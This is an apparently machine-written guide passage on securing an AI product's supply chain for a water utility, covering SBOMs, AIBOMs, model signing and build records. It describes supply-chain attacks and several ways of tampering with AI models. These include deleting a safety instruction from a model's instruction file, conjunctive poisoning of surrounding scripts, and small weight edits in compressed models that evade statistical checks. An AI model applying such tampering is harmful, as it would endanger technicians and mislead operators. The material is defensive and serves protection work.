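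Winning a claim could still be difficult, and even a full payment would arrive long after customers had lost their water. The law firm Pillsbury notes that fault may be hard to establish when nobody can reconstruct why an AI system produced an output. The utility needs its own copies of records showing the model version, the sensor readings and the score for each pump.

### Operators with little bargaining power

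A large utility might get most of these clauses. A town with six pumps may be offered only a standard contract, and NIS2 generally does not cover organisations that small, so the town cannot cite the directive. It should focus on the few terms that let it act on its own: an off switch, operation without the supplier's cloud, and a right to leave with its data. If the supplier refuses even these, the town can keep its schedule of pump inspections and use the product's output only as a supplement.

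Buying jointly gives small operators more leverage. If 12 utilities each pay €60,000 a year, the supplier is negotiating over €720,000 a year. The utilities can also share the cost of advice, so a €24,000 legal review costs each of them €2,000. One auditor can inspect the supplier for all 12, which removes the supplier's objection to repeated visits. EU procurement law allows utilities to buy together or through a central purchasing body.

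Joint purchasing takes longer, and a group contract may not suit every member. It also makes all 12 utilities dependent on the same supplier, so one bad update could affect every member at once. The group can reduce this risk by requiring the supplier to install each new fault-prediction model at two utilities first and wait a month before offering it to the other ten.

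## Requesting, reading and using bills of materials

The contract requires the supplier to list every model, dataset, software library and outside service in the pump product. If that list arrives as a PDF, someone at the utility has to reread it whenever a flaw is reported in a library. A bill of materials puts the same information in a file that a program can search. An SBOM, or software bill of materials, lists the components in a piece of software and how they relate. An AIBOM, or SBOM for AI, extends the list to models, datasets and their origins.

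An operator with a good set of bills of materials can find out within minutes which of its products contain a particular library or model. The files don't show whether a component is safe, and many are incomplete.

### The fields in an SBOM

The current international baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which CISA published with 17 partner agencies in July 2026. It has 17 data fields, nine about the SBOM itself and eight about each component.

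| Fields | What an operator learns from them |
|---|---|
| SBOM author, author signature | Who made the list, and whether anyone has changed it since |
| SBOM version, timestamp | Whether this is the latest list |
| Data format name, data format version | Which programs can read it |
| Tool name, tool version, generation context | How the author made the list, and whether from source code or the finished program |
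| Component name, version, producer, identifiers | Which component this is, exactly |
| Component hash value, hash algorithm | Whether an installed file is the one on the list |
| Component dependency relationship | Which component brought this one in |
| Component licence | On what terms others may use it |

Identifiers matter because unrelated libraries can share a name. One common kind, the package URL, combines the public repository, the name and the version. The package URL for version 1.8.1 of escodegen, a JavaScript library in the npm repository, is `pkg:npm/escodegen@1.8.1`. An operator could search all its SBOMs for that string in seconds.

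CISA also sets out six practices for making and sharing SBOMs. The most demanding is that an SBOM should include the libraries that other libraries bring in, however many levels down, so that readers can conclude that a flaw in an unlisted component does not affect them. Each release should come with a new SBOM.

If a value is missing, the author should say whether they don't know it or are withholding it. The utility can copy the distinction into its record of known unknowns.

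Issuing a new SBOM for every change works badly for hosted services. CISA accepts that these services change so often that this could overwhelm both the provider and the customer, and it leaves the question of how to handle them open for further work.

### What an AIBOM adds

The pump product needs an ordinary SBOM for its libraries and drivers, but that SBOM would not show what data the models were trained on. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies and working with the European Commission, published guidance on what information to add, grouped into seven clusters.

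| Cluster | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Author, signature and date of the AIBOM |
| System | 9 | Components, data flow, use of customers' data |
| Models | 13 | Identifier, hash, producer, training methods |
| Datasets | 10 | Provenance, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, link to a hardware bill of materials |
| Security | 4 | Security controls, certificates, where to find known vulnerabilities |
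| Performance indicators | 2 | Resistance to manipulation, uptime |
| Total | 50 | |

Friedman and Leiserson put the total at 48, but the guidance's own lists contain 50.

A few of these elements would be the most useful to the utility. The system's data flow would show that pump details leave the site for Developer B's hosted model, and its data usage would show whether anyone trains on them. A model's identifier, version and hash identify the exact file that the AIBOM describes. Under the guidance, the model description includes known weaknesses and the model's lineage, meaning which earlier model it came from. Dataset provenance covers where the data came from and how it was labelled, but not who labelled it, so the utility still has to request the contractor's name separately. A dataset's median and skewness would be much less useful to the utility.

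The working group considered an element for how much an AI system can decide by itself, but left it out. That information would help operators estimate the damage from a compromise, so the utility adds its own line stating that the pump product cannot start or stop a pump.

### A minimum that may not be one

Friedman led much of the US government's SBOM work during more than a decade at two agencies. He and Leiserson argue that the G7 list is not a true minimum, partly because the guidance states that its elements are not mandatory. Some elements are also open-ended. A supplier could fill in "security controls" with two words or forty pages, and no program could compare the results. Friedman and Leiserson also object that the G7 agencies wrote the list without the open process behind the original SBOM elements, in which software companies, open-source developers and security researchers took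 part.

The complaint about voluntariness is the weakest of these, because CISA's SBOM elements create no new requirements either, and a customer can make any voluntary list binding by putting it in a contract. But the complaint about open-ended elements is serious for anyone who hopes to search or compare AIBOMs automatically.

The G7 working group says its list of elements is neither exhaustive nor final, and warns that an SBOM for AI is not enough by itself to improve security. Operators also have to connect the SBOM to tools that scan for vulnerabilities and to suppliers' security notices.

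Friedman and Leiserson suggest starting with a smaller set of fields, alongside a full SBOM. They consider 18 of these fields achievable now and say five need more work.

| | Achievable now | Harder to standardise |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Name, version or date, location, hash or equivalent, sensitivity, licence, supplier, creator, supporting documents | Original sources, lineage, country of origin, processing history |
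| Model | Name, version, identifiers, hash or equivalent, licence, supplier, original developer, lineage, supporting documents | Role in the system |

The smaller set is a better basis for a request because a supplier can fill in most of it without interpretation. However, some of the harder fields are among those an operator most needs. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that many of the largest developers treat the origin of their training data as a trade secret, but would still keep the fields and have suppliers record the gaps.

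The utility asks for all 18 achievable fields for every model and dataset. For the fault-prediction model, it also insists on the data's original sources and processing history, because the supplier assembled that data itself and can't attribute missing information to another developer.

### SPDX and CycloneDX

Nearly all SBOMs come in one of two file formats, and both now have fields for AI.

| | SPDX | CycloneDX |
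|---|---|---|
| Maintained by | The Linux Foundation | OWASP, a software-security non-profit, with the standards body Ecma |
| Formal standard | ISO/IEC 5962:2021 | ECMA-424 |
| Original emphasis | Licences | Security |
| Fields for AI models | From version 3.0 | From version 1.5 |

The choice of format matters less than suppliers' marketing might suggest. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) found that two popular tools produced the same results in either format, apart from the syntax. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format that other programs can read.

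The version is more important. The ISO standard for SPDX dates from 2021, before the format had AI fields, so a supplier could comply with it and still have no standard way to describe a model's training. The utility's request therefore specifies SPDX 3.0 or later, or CycloneDX 1.5 or later.

Suppliers can also add their own fields. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) extended CycloneDX with fields such as the conditions of access to training data and the settings a model runs with. Such fields inform human readers, but a customer's software will probably ignore any field it doesn't recognise.

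### Reading one entry

Here is part of an invented AIBOM for the pump product, in CycloneDX format. It describes the on-site language model, which the supplier fine-tuned from Developer A's open-weight model. The hash is shortened.

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "manufacturer": {"name": "The supplier"},
  "name": "pump-advice",
  "version": "2.4.1",
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9ad3...07f2"}],
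  "licenses": [{"license": {"name": "Developer A model licence"}}],
  "pedigree": {"ancestors": [
    {"type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "developer-a-base", "version": "3.0"}]},
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {"datasets": [
      {"type": "dataset", "name": "supplier-repair-reports-2025"},
      {"type": "dataset", "name": "Base training data: WITHHELD by Developer A"}]},
    "considerations": {
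      "technicalLimitations": ["Not tested on submersible pumps"]}
  }
}
```

| Line | What it means | What the utility does with it |
|---|---|---|
| type | The component is a model, not a library | Files it with the other models |
| manufacturer | The supplier made this version | Sends questions about it to the supplier |
| name, version | Release 2.4.1 of the advice model | Compares this with the version on its server |
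| hashes | A SHA-256 hash of the weights file | Computes the hash of the installed file and compares the two |
| licenses | Developer A's terms apply | Checks that they allow use in a water system |
| pedigree | The supplier started from Developer A's version 3.0 | Watches for reports of problems with version 3.0 |
| datasets, first entry | The supplier's own repair reports | Asks who wrote them and who checked them |
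| datasets, second entry | Developer A will not disclose its data | Records a known unknown |
| technicalLimitations | Nobody has tried the model on submersible pumps | Finds that 22 of its 150 pumps are submersible and excludes them |

The last line justifies the trouble of reading the file, because nothing in the sales material mentioned submersible pumps.

The entry for Developer A's model has no hash, so the utility cannot check that the supplier started from the genuine file. The supplier should be able to add one easily if it kept a copy of what it downloaded.

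The supplier wrote all of this itself, and even a signed AIBOM would not show that the dataset really contains repair reports.

### When a library turns out to be vulnerable

Suppose researchers announce a flaw in version 3 of a library that reads configuration files. The flaw lets an attacker run commands on a machine by getting a specially made file onto it. The utility uses 60 software products and has SBOMs for 35 of them (all details are invented).

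A search finds the library in two products, the alarm-display software and the pump product. The pump product's supplier didn't choose the library; it is a dependency of another library that the supplier uses to run the on-site language model. The remaining 33 products with SBOMs don't contain the library if their SBOMs are complete. The search doesn't cover the 25 products without SBOMs, so the utility emails their suppliers, starting with those whose software can control equipment.

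A product may contain a faulty function and never use it, so finding the library doesn't show whether the flaw affects the product. Suppliers can state whether it does in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, a machine-readable notice that gives the status of one vulnerability in one version of a product.

| Status | Meaning | The utility's response |
|---|---|---|
| Under investigation | The supplier doesn't know yet | Restricts who can send files to the product and sets a date to ask again |
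| Affected | The flaw is a risk in this product | Applies the supplier's temporary protection or disconnects the product |
| Fixed | This version contains a repair | Tests the version, then installs it |
| Not affected | The flaw is not a risk in this product | Asks for the reason and moves on to more urgent work |

The alarm-display supplier replies "affected" and advises blocking file uploads until it releases a fix on Friday. The pump supplier replies "not affected", saying its product never calls the faulty function. This statement covers only the version it names. The next release might call the function, so the utility checks for a new statement with each update.

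These statements can save a lot of work. Zhou and colleagues ran two vulnerability scanners on SBOMs for open-source projects, then inspected the code of 16 projects by hand. Only nine of the 113 vulnerabilities the scanners had reported in those 16 were real, a false-alarm rate of 92%. The main cause was that the programs never used the vulnerable code. At that rate, a utility whose scanner produced 50 warnings would have about four that mattered. Sixteen projects is a small sample, and in one of them four of nine warnings were real, so the utility should not dismiss warnings just because most are false on average.

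Zhou and colleagues doubt that VEX is a good solution, because it is only a format for passing on a conclusion and moves the work of reaching that conclusion from the customer to the supplier. This is still an improvement, since the supplier knows its own code and one analysis can serve every customer. But a supplier that answers "not affected" also avoids having to repair anything. For the update service, where a mistake could have serious consequences, the utility asks the supplier to name the faulty function and show that a file crafted to trigger the fault has no effect.

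### How accurate SBOMs are

False alarms waste time, but a component missing from an SBOM is more dangerous because it triggers no warning. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) tested three widely used SBOM generators on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects. It compared each SBOM with the project's lock file, which records the exact version of every library the project installs.

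| Tool | Share of JavaScript libraries found | Share of Rust libraries found |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% |
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |

The low figures are less alarming than they look because Syft and Trivy often leave out development dependencies, the libraries that programmers use to build and test a product but don't normally ship with it. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 shipped libraries and none of the 4,930 development ones.

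Whether that is a fault depends on what the operator wants to know. A list of shipped libraries shows what is running on the utility's server, but not whether an attacker could have reached the product while the supplier was building it. Malware like LiteLLM's could give an attacker that access by stealing credentials from a programmer's laptop.

When Prado and colleagues removed the lock files, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs. An empty SBOM matches no vulnerabilities, so a customer who only searched it for known vulnerabilities might think the product was safe. The tools also gave some libraries different names, which can prevent a match with a vulnerability notice. None of the three tools filled in the supplier of any component, although the US baseline had included that field since 2021.

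Lock files help tools produce accurate SBOMs. With them, Zhou and colleagues found that Syft and Trivy listed every library correctly in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects. But Prado and colleagues measured Trivy's accuracy on Rust at 83.85%. The two teams used different versions of Trivy, which may explain the difference. Both teams checked SBOMs against lock files, so their accuracy figures leave out code that a programmer copied in by hand.

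A bill of materials that lists more components can be less accurate. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) found that GitHub's tool listed more Python and Java components than Microsoft's but was less accurate in both languages. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that accuracy was moderate for detecting Python packages and poor for details such as suppliers and licences.

On this evidence, recipients can expect accurate SBOMs only from some tools, some languages and projects with lock files, although CISA, in explaining its July changes, claims that they can now "expect SBOM data to be accurate". The utility therefore does its own spot check, looking in the SBOM for ten libraries picked from the pump product's installation on a test server. It finds nine. The missing one is a graphics-chip library that the supplier's installer adds after the supplier's tool has generated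 the SBOM. The supplier starts generating its SBOMs from the finished installation instead.

### How much AIBOMs of public models contain

An operator can also generate an AIBOM for an open-weight model without asking anyone, using a program that collects whatever information is on the model's Hugging Face page. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) did this for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, using an OWASP generator that also scores each AIBOM out of 100 for completeness.

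The mean score was 54.31, and no model scored below 46.60 or above 68.70. The scores are easier to interpret by category. The last column below shows the points available multiplied by the average coverage.

| Category | Points available | Average coverage | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required structure, such as format name and serial number | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 20 | 40% | 8.00 |
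| Basic facts, such as name, version and licence | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card: data, limitations, safety and similar | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| Links to code, papers and downloads | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |

The categories add up to 57 points, and deductions for missing fields bring the mean down to 54.31. More than a third of the total comes from the required structure, which every file had in full. The model card, where an operator would look for AI-specific information, contributes less than six of a possible 30 points.

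Only 39.35% of the AIBOMs named any dataset, 16.74% gave technical limitations and 9.76% had a safety-risk assessment. Nearly all had a description, but Erfan and colleagues found meaningful text in just 211 of these descriptions (0.22%) and placeholders in the rest.

The generator is probably responsible for some of these gaps. Seven model-card fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were blank in all 97,940 files. It is unlikely that no publisher had described an intended use, so the generator probably missed this information. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction limitations may influence which fields appear. The placeholder descriptions could have the same cause.

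The dataset figure is better evidence about publishers, because the generator did find datasets for tens of thousands of models. It found them for 64.93% of models that linked to a research paper and 35.35% of those that did not. Some publishers of the remaining models may have described their data in ordinary sentences that the generator couldn't interpret.

An operator can tell which of the two causes left a field blank by opening the model's page. When the utility generates an AIBOM for Developer A's model, the fields for intended use and limitations are both blank. The page has two paragraphs on intended use but doesn't mention any limitations. The utility copies in the intended use by hand and asks Developer A about the limitations through the supplier.

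The results are also a reason not to use completeness scores in contracts. Requiring a score of 80 out of 100 would have excluded every model in the study, and the easiest way to raise a score is to fill blank fields with meaningless text. Contracts work better when they name the fields that must have real content.

### Records made during training

Most AIBOMs are written after the model is built and depend on the memory and honesty of whoever fills them in. Two research projects try to create the record while developers build the model.

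*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate signed records for the training data, the training code, the weights, the settings and the software that runs the model. Each record contains hashes and links to the records it came from. The utility's search could not find a vulnerable library that was used in training but is absent from the installed product. With these records, someone could follow the links from the library to every model trained with it.

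Safronov and colleagues compare their design with SPDX, CycloneDX and ordinary model cards and conclude that it does better at four tasks, but they chose the tasks themselves and report no measurements. They state that by "trusted" they do not mean secure, because the scheme assumes that data providers and signers are honest. The scheme also has no way yet to withdraw a record after someone discovers that a dataset was poisoned, and signing very large datasets in full may be impractical.

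*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a working platform that keeps the training records instead of leaving this to the developer. Developers upload the data, a starting model and the settings, but cannot run their own code. The platform trains the model, hashes all the inputs and outputs, and signs the resulting AIBOM. Producing the AIBOM took less than half a second on average, whether training took 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

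A record of this kind would stop a supplier from training on one dataset and declaring another. It would not show whether the declared data was bad. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned data in a valid format would pass unnoticed. The platform is a proof of concept and handles only classification (sorting examples into categories) and regression (predicting numbers). It might therefore suit the utility's fault-prediction model, but not the language models.

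The arrangement also depends on who runs the platform, because a supplier running its own copy would hold the key that signs the AIBOMs and could sign false ones. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a service. Until one exists, the utility can ask the supplier to hash its training data automatically at the start of each run and give the log to an outside auditor.

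### What the EU will require

From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of most products with digital elements to draw up an SBOM. Suppliers that sell in Europe will therefore need the tools and practices to make one, which should weaken the objection that an SBOM is too much trouble. Prado and colleagues warn that a manufacturer could unknowingly breach the Act through its choice of tool.

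The Act requires manufacturers to include the SBOM in the technical documentation, which authorities can demand to see, but not to give customers a copy. Because the SBOM covers software, a manufacturer could probably comply without describing any training datasets. The EU's AI Act requires documentation of training data for high-risk systems, though not in the form of an AIBOM, as Friedman and Leiserson note.

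The required depth is limited too. The Cyber Resilience Act requires at least the top-level dependencies, the libraries that a manufacturer chose to include, whereas CISA wants every level. The utility keeps its own clause requesting every level, because the vulnerable library in the pump product was one the supplier had not chosen, and an SBOM that met only the Act's minimum would have left it out.

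## Verifying that software and model files are authentic

The AIBOM lists a hash for the on-site language model's weights, and the supplier's update service has just delivered a file that matches it. But an intruder who controls the update service could have sent a false file and a false AIBOM together. The utility can rule this out only by checking the delivery against something the intruder could not have changed. It follows six steps:

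1. Get the supplier's signing identity by a separate route.
2. Decide exactly which version to accept.
3. Compute the hash of every file in the package.
4. Check that the signature covers those hashes and that the expected signer made it.
5. Compare the build record with the way the supplier agreed to build the product.
6. Repeat the check whenever the server loads the model, and refuse to load it if the check fails.

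The steps cover the two on-site models and the software around them, but not the hosted model, whose files the utility never receives.

### Whose signature, and which version

If a verification program is not configured with the expected signer's identity, it may accept any valid signature, including an intruder's. The operator therefore has to get that identity from a source other than the package. In the fictional case, the utility writes the supplier's public key into the contract and confirms it by telephone with the engineer who demonstrated the release process.

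After the March 2026 attack, LiteLLM began signing its Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of the program. It recommends fetching the public key for checking signatures from a specific commit, a saved state of the source code identified by a hash. Changing the commit would change its hash, so a customer who recorded the hash in April can ignore later edits to the repository. But a new customer who reads the instructions after an intruder has edited them would get the intruder's key.

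Pinning a dependency by version number alone is not safe. Until July 2026, a publisher could add new files to an old release on PyPI, so an attacker with a stolen account could have poisoned a version that customers had used for years. Willison quotes Seth Larson, who works on PyPI's security, as saying that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, and that nobody is known to have exploited the weakness. A lock file with hashes also protects against it, but the common command `pip freeze` records only names and version numbers.

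According to PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM, the malicious March releases were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, and users downloaded them more than 119,000 times. At the normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, PyPI would have expected roughly 258,000 in that time, so between 40% and 50% of installations were taking the newest version instead of specifying an exact one. LiteLLM's official Docker image specifies exact versions and was unaffected. LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but the normal rate would allow only 68,000 installations in that time, so PyPI's longer figure fits the download count better.

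### Signing a model as a set of files

A model arrives as a directory. Besides the weights, it usually contains settings, a tokenizer (which splits text into the pieces the model processes) and sometimes a template or standing instructions. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign all of these together, from an industry group called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

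The signing program computes a hash for each file, writes a list of file names and hashes, and signs the list. It saves the result as a separate file, so the model does not change. According to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, the standard's software, a verifier checks the signature on the list, then computes the hashes again and compares them with those in the list.

The signer can use an ordinary secret key, a company certificate or Sigstore, an open-source signing service that removes the need to guard a key for years. To use Sigstore, the signer logs in to an account at an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore checks the login and issues a short-lived certificate that ties a temporary key to the account. The signer's program signs the list with that key, and Sigstore adds the signature to a public log from which nobody can remove entries unnoticed. *Sentry*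 (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) explains that a verifier checks this log as well as the signature. The verifier must also supply the account and identity provider it expects, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show.

A public signing log cannot stop a thief from signing with a stolen account, but each signature adds an entry that the account's owner can find by monitoring the log.

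This kind of verification needs a connection to Sigstore's public services. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) therefore recommends ordinary keys or certificates for isolated networks. The utility's server is allowed to connect only to the supplier and Developer B, so the utility uses the key in its contract.

### When only the instructions change

An intruder can make the on-site model give dangerous advice without changing its weights. Suppose a file of standing instructions tells the model to remind technicians to isolate the power before they open a pump, and the intruder deletes only that instruction. The file names and shortened hashes below are invented.

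| File | Hash the supplier signed | Hash on the server | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | 9ad3...07f2 | 9ad3...07f2 | Yes |
| tokenizer.json | 51be...c80d | 51be...c80d | Yes |
| config.json | 2f70...11ab | 2f70...11ab | Yes |
| instructions.txt | c6e4...9a35 | 08d1...e7bc | No |

If the supplier signed only the weights, the utility checks the first row and finds nothing wrong, whereas a signature covering the whole directory lets it detect the change by checking the last row.

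If the intruder put the new hash, 08d1...e7bc, into the signed list, the supplier's signature would no longer match the list. The intruder could instead sign the new list with a different key. Every hash would then match and the signature would be valid, so the utility could detect the forgery only by checking who signed the list. The utility therefore needs the supplier's key before it opens the package. It also sets the verifier to reject any file that is not on the list, in case the intruder adds one.

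Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested a related attack that alters the scripts and settings around a model but not its weights. On five recent models without defences, the change reached the user 91% to 100% of the time. When a signature covered the weights but not the scripts and settings, it still reached the user 75% to 82% of the time.

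The drop in the rate is odd, because signing the weights does not affect the altered files. Arif and colleagues attribute variation in these figures to differences in how tasks display and filter a model's output. They conclude that signing all the files blocks the attack, which follows from how signatures work. The payloads were harmless, such as a visible banner, but the same method could give a technician instructions that omit a safety step. Signing all the files would still not detect a change that the publisher made before signing.

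### What a build record adds

A signature identifies who approved a file, while a build record describes how the file was made. The usual format for a build record is an in-toto statement, a signed claim that identifies one or more files by their hashes and states something about them. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies that a statement about a build should include the source code that went in, the service that ran the build and the settings it used.

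SLSA also grades builds. Build Level 1 requires a record of how the software was built. At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so a programmer cannot simply write one by hand. At Level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and prevents the build steps from accessing its signing key.

Model signatures and bills of materials can both be written as in-toto statements. In a discussion among Sigstore's developers, ralphbean asks whether the model signature should also cover the hashes of the other statements. Until that is settled, an operator should check that the signature, bill of materials and build record all give the same hash for the weights. Otherwise, a genuine build record for last year's model could accompany this year's model.

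After the security review, the supplier agreed to release fault-prediction models only from a dedicated machine. The utility can now check every build record for that machine and reject a release that came from anywhere else, even if its signature is valid.

Since November 2024, the Python package index PyPI has accepted signed statements about where a release came from (PyPI, 2024). These statements build on Trusted Publishing, in which a build service proves its identity to PyPI for each release and receives a short-lived credential. Trail of Bits' engineers chose Sigstore for signing so that maintainers would not have to manage keys (Trail of Bits, *Attestations*, 2024).

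### Malicious releases that appear authentic

A few weeks later, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python library for image-recognition models. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes two rounds of malicious releases. In the first, the attackers tampered with a cache that the project's build service reused between builds. The service then built, attested and published the malicious packages as usual. In the second, they used an old PyPI token that the project had never cancelled, so those packages had no attestations and matched no activity in the source code.

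In the first round of the Ultralytics attack, the malicious packages carried valid attestations that correctly identified the project's own build service. The attackers therefore did not need to bypass anything, although Ultralytics' chief executive said the attack appeared to have "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". Socket, a security company, reports that William Woodruff of Trail of Bits answered him by pointing to the valid attestations. The attestations also let investigators tell at once that the malicious code had entered through the source code or the build.

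The same thing happened on a larger scale in May 2026 to TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries. Attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls this the first documented case on npm of malicious packages with valid build records. Kurmi (2026), whose company detected the attack, reports that the records met SLSA Build Level 3. According to Security Boulevard's *the tanstack npm supply chain attack that hit 170 packages* (2026), the project's own publishing step never ran because tests had failed. The malware published itself during the build's testing and cleanup steps.

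| Malicious release | How it got out | What an authenticity check would find |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, first round | The project's build service | Valid attestations |
| Ultralytics, second round | A leftover token | No attestations, unlike earlier releases |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A stolen token | Probably no attestations, as with earlier releases |
| TanStack, May 2026 | The project's build service | Valid build records |
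| LiteLLM, October 2026 | The project's release system | A valid signature |

A missing attestation is a warning only if the customer expects one. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing after the March attack, so before then a release without attestations would have looked normal. Customers could have spotted the second round of the Ultralytics attack only if their installation software had recorded that earlier releases had attestations.

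Comparing a package with its source code can catch malware added after the code was committed. In March, an attacker uploaded malicious LiteLLM packages straight to PyPI, so LiteLLM's source code stayed clean. LiteLLM has since compared each of its audited releases with the matching commit. This comparison would not help if the attacker had changed the source code too.

A simpler protection is to wait before installing new releases. PyPI recommends setting installation software to ignore releases less than, for example, three days old. Both malicious batches of LiteLLM were gone within three hours, so a customer who waited three days would have avoided them without checking a signature. The delay should not apply to urgent security fixes. Waiting also depends on someone else installing or scanning the release first. In March, 13 concerned users reported LiteLLM to PyPI. If every user had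 waited, security researchers would have had to report it instead.

The utility's contract already gives it 30 days to test a new model. For software libraries, it uses a three-day wait, and a named manager must approve any exception. Neither period would catch malicious code that an attacker leaves inactive for a month. The tests of content and behaviour in the next section are meant to catch such code.

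### Compressed models and the lost link to the original

An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines often uses a compressed copy because the original needs too much memory. Quantization compresses a model by storing its weights at lower numerical precision, and might use about 4 bits per weight instead of 16. The quantization program divides the weights into blocks, chooses a scale for each block, and stores each weight as a small whole number. The software that runs the model later multiplies each number by its block's scale.

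If two weights are 0.71 and 0.32 and the scale is 0.1, the program stores 7 and 3, which stand for 0.70 and 0.30. With a scale of 0.105, it also stores 7 and 3, but they stand for 0.735 and 0.315. Both results are reasonable approximations, but the two resulting files and the original all have different hashes, so the developer's signature on the original cannot be used to verify either one.

Whoever compresses a model can sign the new file, but the signature shows only who made it. It would be just as valid if that person had also altered a few weights. To check that a compressed file came from the signed original, an outsider has to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file.

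Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether outsiders have enough information to verify compressed model files. They took the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a common format for compressed models, and excluded two that contained no weights. None of the remaining 198 recorded everything Liu and Tsai's procedure requires. Up to 148 had the original weights available, along with any calibration data, which helps the compression program choose the scales. But none recorded the full details of how the compression program was built, and GGUF has no field for them.

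Some of the files can still be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tried eight files from four repositories with unusually good documentation. They reproduced one using only the published descriptions, and seven on an ordinary PC processor after adding two missing details. One was a list of the precision used for each part of the model. The other was a compiler setting that controls whether the processor rounds a number once or twice when it multiplies and adds, which can change the chosen scale. Fixing that setting barely changed the model's quality in their test.

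The calibration data was harder to reproduce. When Liu and Tsai recomputed it from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly, and using the recomputed data changed 141 of the 335 arrays of weights in the compressed model. A publisher therefore has to supply the exact calibration file.

Without an exact match, a checker has to decide how much difference to accept as harmless, and an attacker can hide changes within that margin. Liu and Tsai found that random small edits to almost 0.2% of the weights could pass as normal variation between computers. Carefully chosen edits were more harmful. By changing the numbers for a single word, they made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their three statistical checks detected the change. The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

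In the pump case, the supplier compresses its fine-tuned model before delivery. The utility asks the supplier to sign the compressed files together with a record of the original model's hash, the precision list, the calibration file, the program version and the compiler setting. An outside reviewer repeats the compression once and gets the same hash for the compressed weights.

The evidence linking the supplier's model to Developer A's is weaker. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the result needs new hashes and a new signature (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*). Because repeating the fine-tuning exactly would be much harder than repeating the compression, the utility has to rely on the supplier's account of that step and records this as a known unknown. Even if repeating the compression produced an exact match,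 it would also reproduce any backdoor that was already in the original.

### Few signatures and missing checks

An operator should expect many components to arrive unsigned. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined almost 5.9 billion commits of public source code and found that 17.59% were signed. About 99% of the signed commits used PGP, an older method that PyPI has dropped, and only 0.02% used the family that includes Sigstore. These figures cover code, and signing models is a newer practice. NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue using the OpenSSF standard, and HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the standard, reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting it too.

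Developer A does not sign its model (an invented detail). The supplier can still compare the hash of its download with one published on Developer A's own website, and keep the hash to detect later changes to the file on Hugging Face. This is weaker than a signature because an intruder might have changed both the file and the published hash before the supplier first checked them.

Signing a model protects it only if someone checks the signature. Kliukovkin studied KServe, a widely used program for running models on groups of servers. When a model is kept as ordinary files in online storage, KServe downloads them at start-up and passes them to the server without verifying them, so anyone who can change the stored files can change the model. Kliukovkin has proposed a built-in check to KServe's developers, who are still reviewing it. Customers who use NVIDIA's signed models also have to arrange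 signature checks themselves.

The time hashing takes is a poor reason to skip the check. Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, estimate that an ordinary processor can need several minutes to hash a 100 GB model. Kliukovkin found that the delay depends on when the hashing happens. Downloading a 140 GB model took about 37 minutes, and hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1%. Hashing it afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the computer had to read the whole model from disk again. Gan and Ghodsi used graphics chips to make hashing up to 269 times faster, although the gain for SHA-256 was at most 30 times. The utility's compressed model is only 5 GB (also an invented figure), so hashing the files before every load is practical.

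The utility adopts several rules from Kliukovkin's design. The server refuses to load a model if the signature is wrong, the verifier crashes, or the signature file is missing, since an intruder who can replace a model can easily delete the signature beside it. A warning that lets the model start anyway gives no protection. The server also checks the model's name and version, because an old release with a known fault still has a valid signature.

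Because the product will not load a file that fails verification, an intruder could stop it by damaging one file. The utility therefore keeps the last verified version on separate storage and reverts to it after a failed check. If that version also fails, crews go back to inspecting pumps on a fixed schedule until someone finds the cause.

A file could also change in the short time between being checked and being used. The utility makes the model directory read-only before the check begins. This stops most programs from changing a file, but not an intruder with full control of the server. Detecting changes by such an intruder would require proof from the hardware.

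Once a quarter, a technician changes one character of the instructions file on a test server and confirms that the model refuses to start.

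## Checking models for malicious code and hidden behaviour

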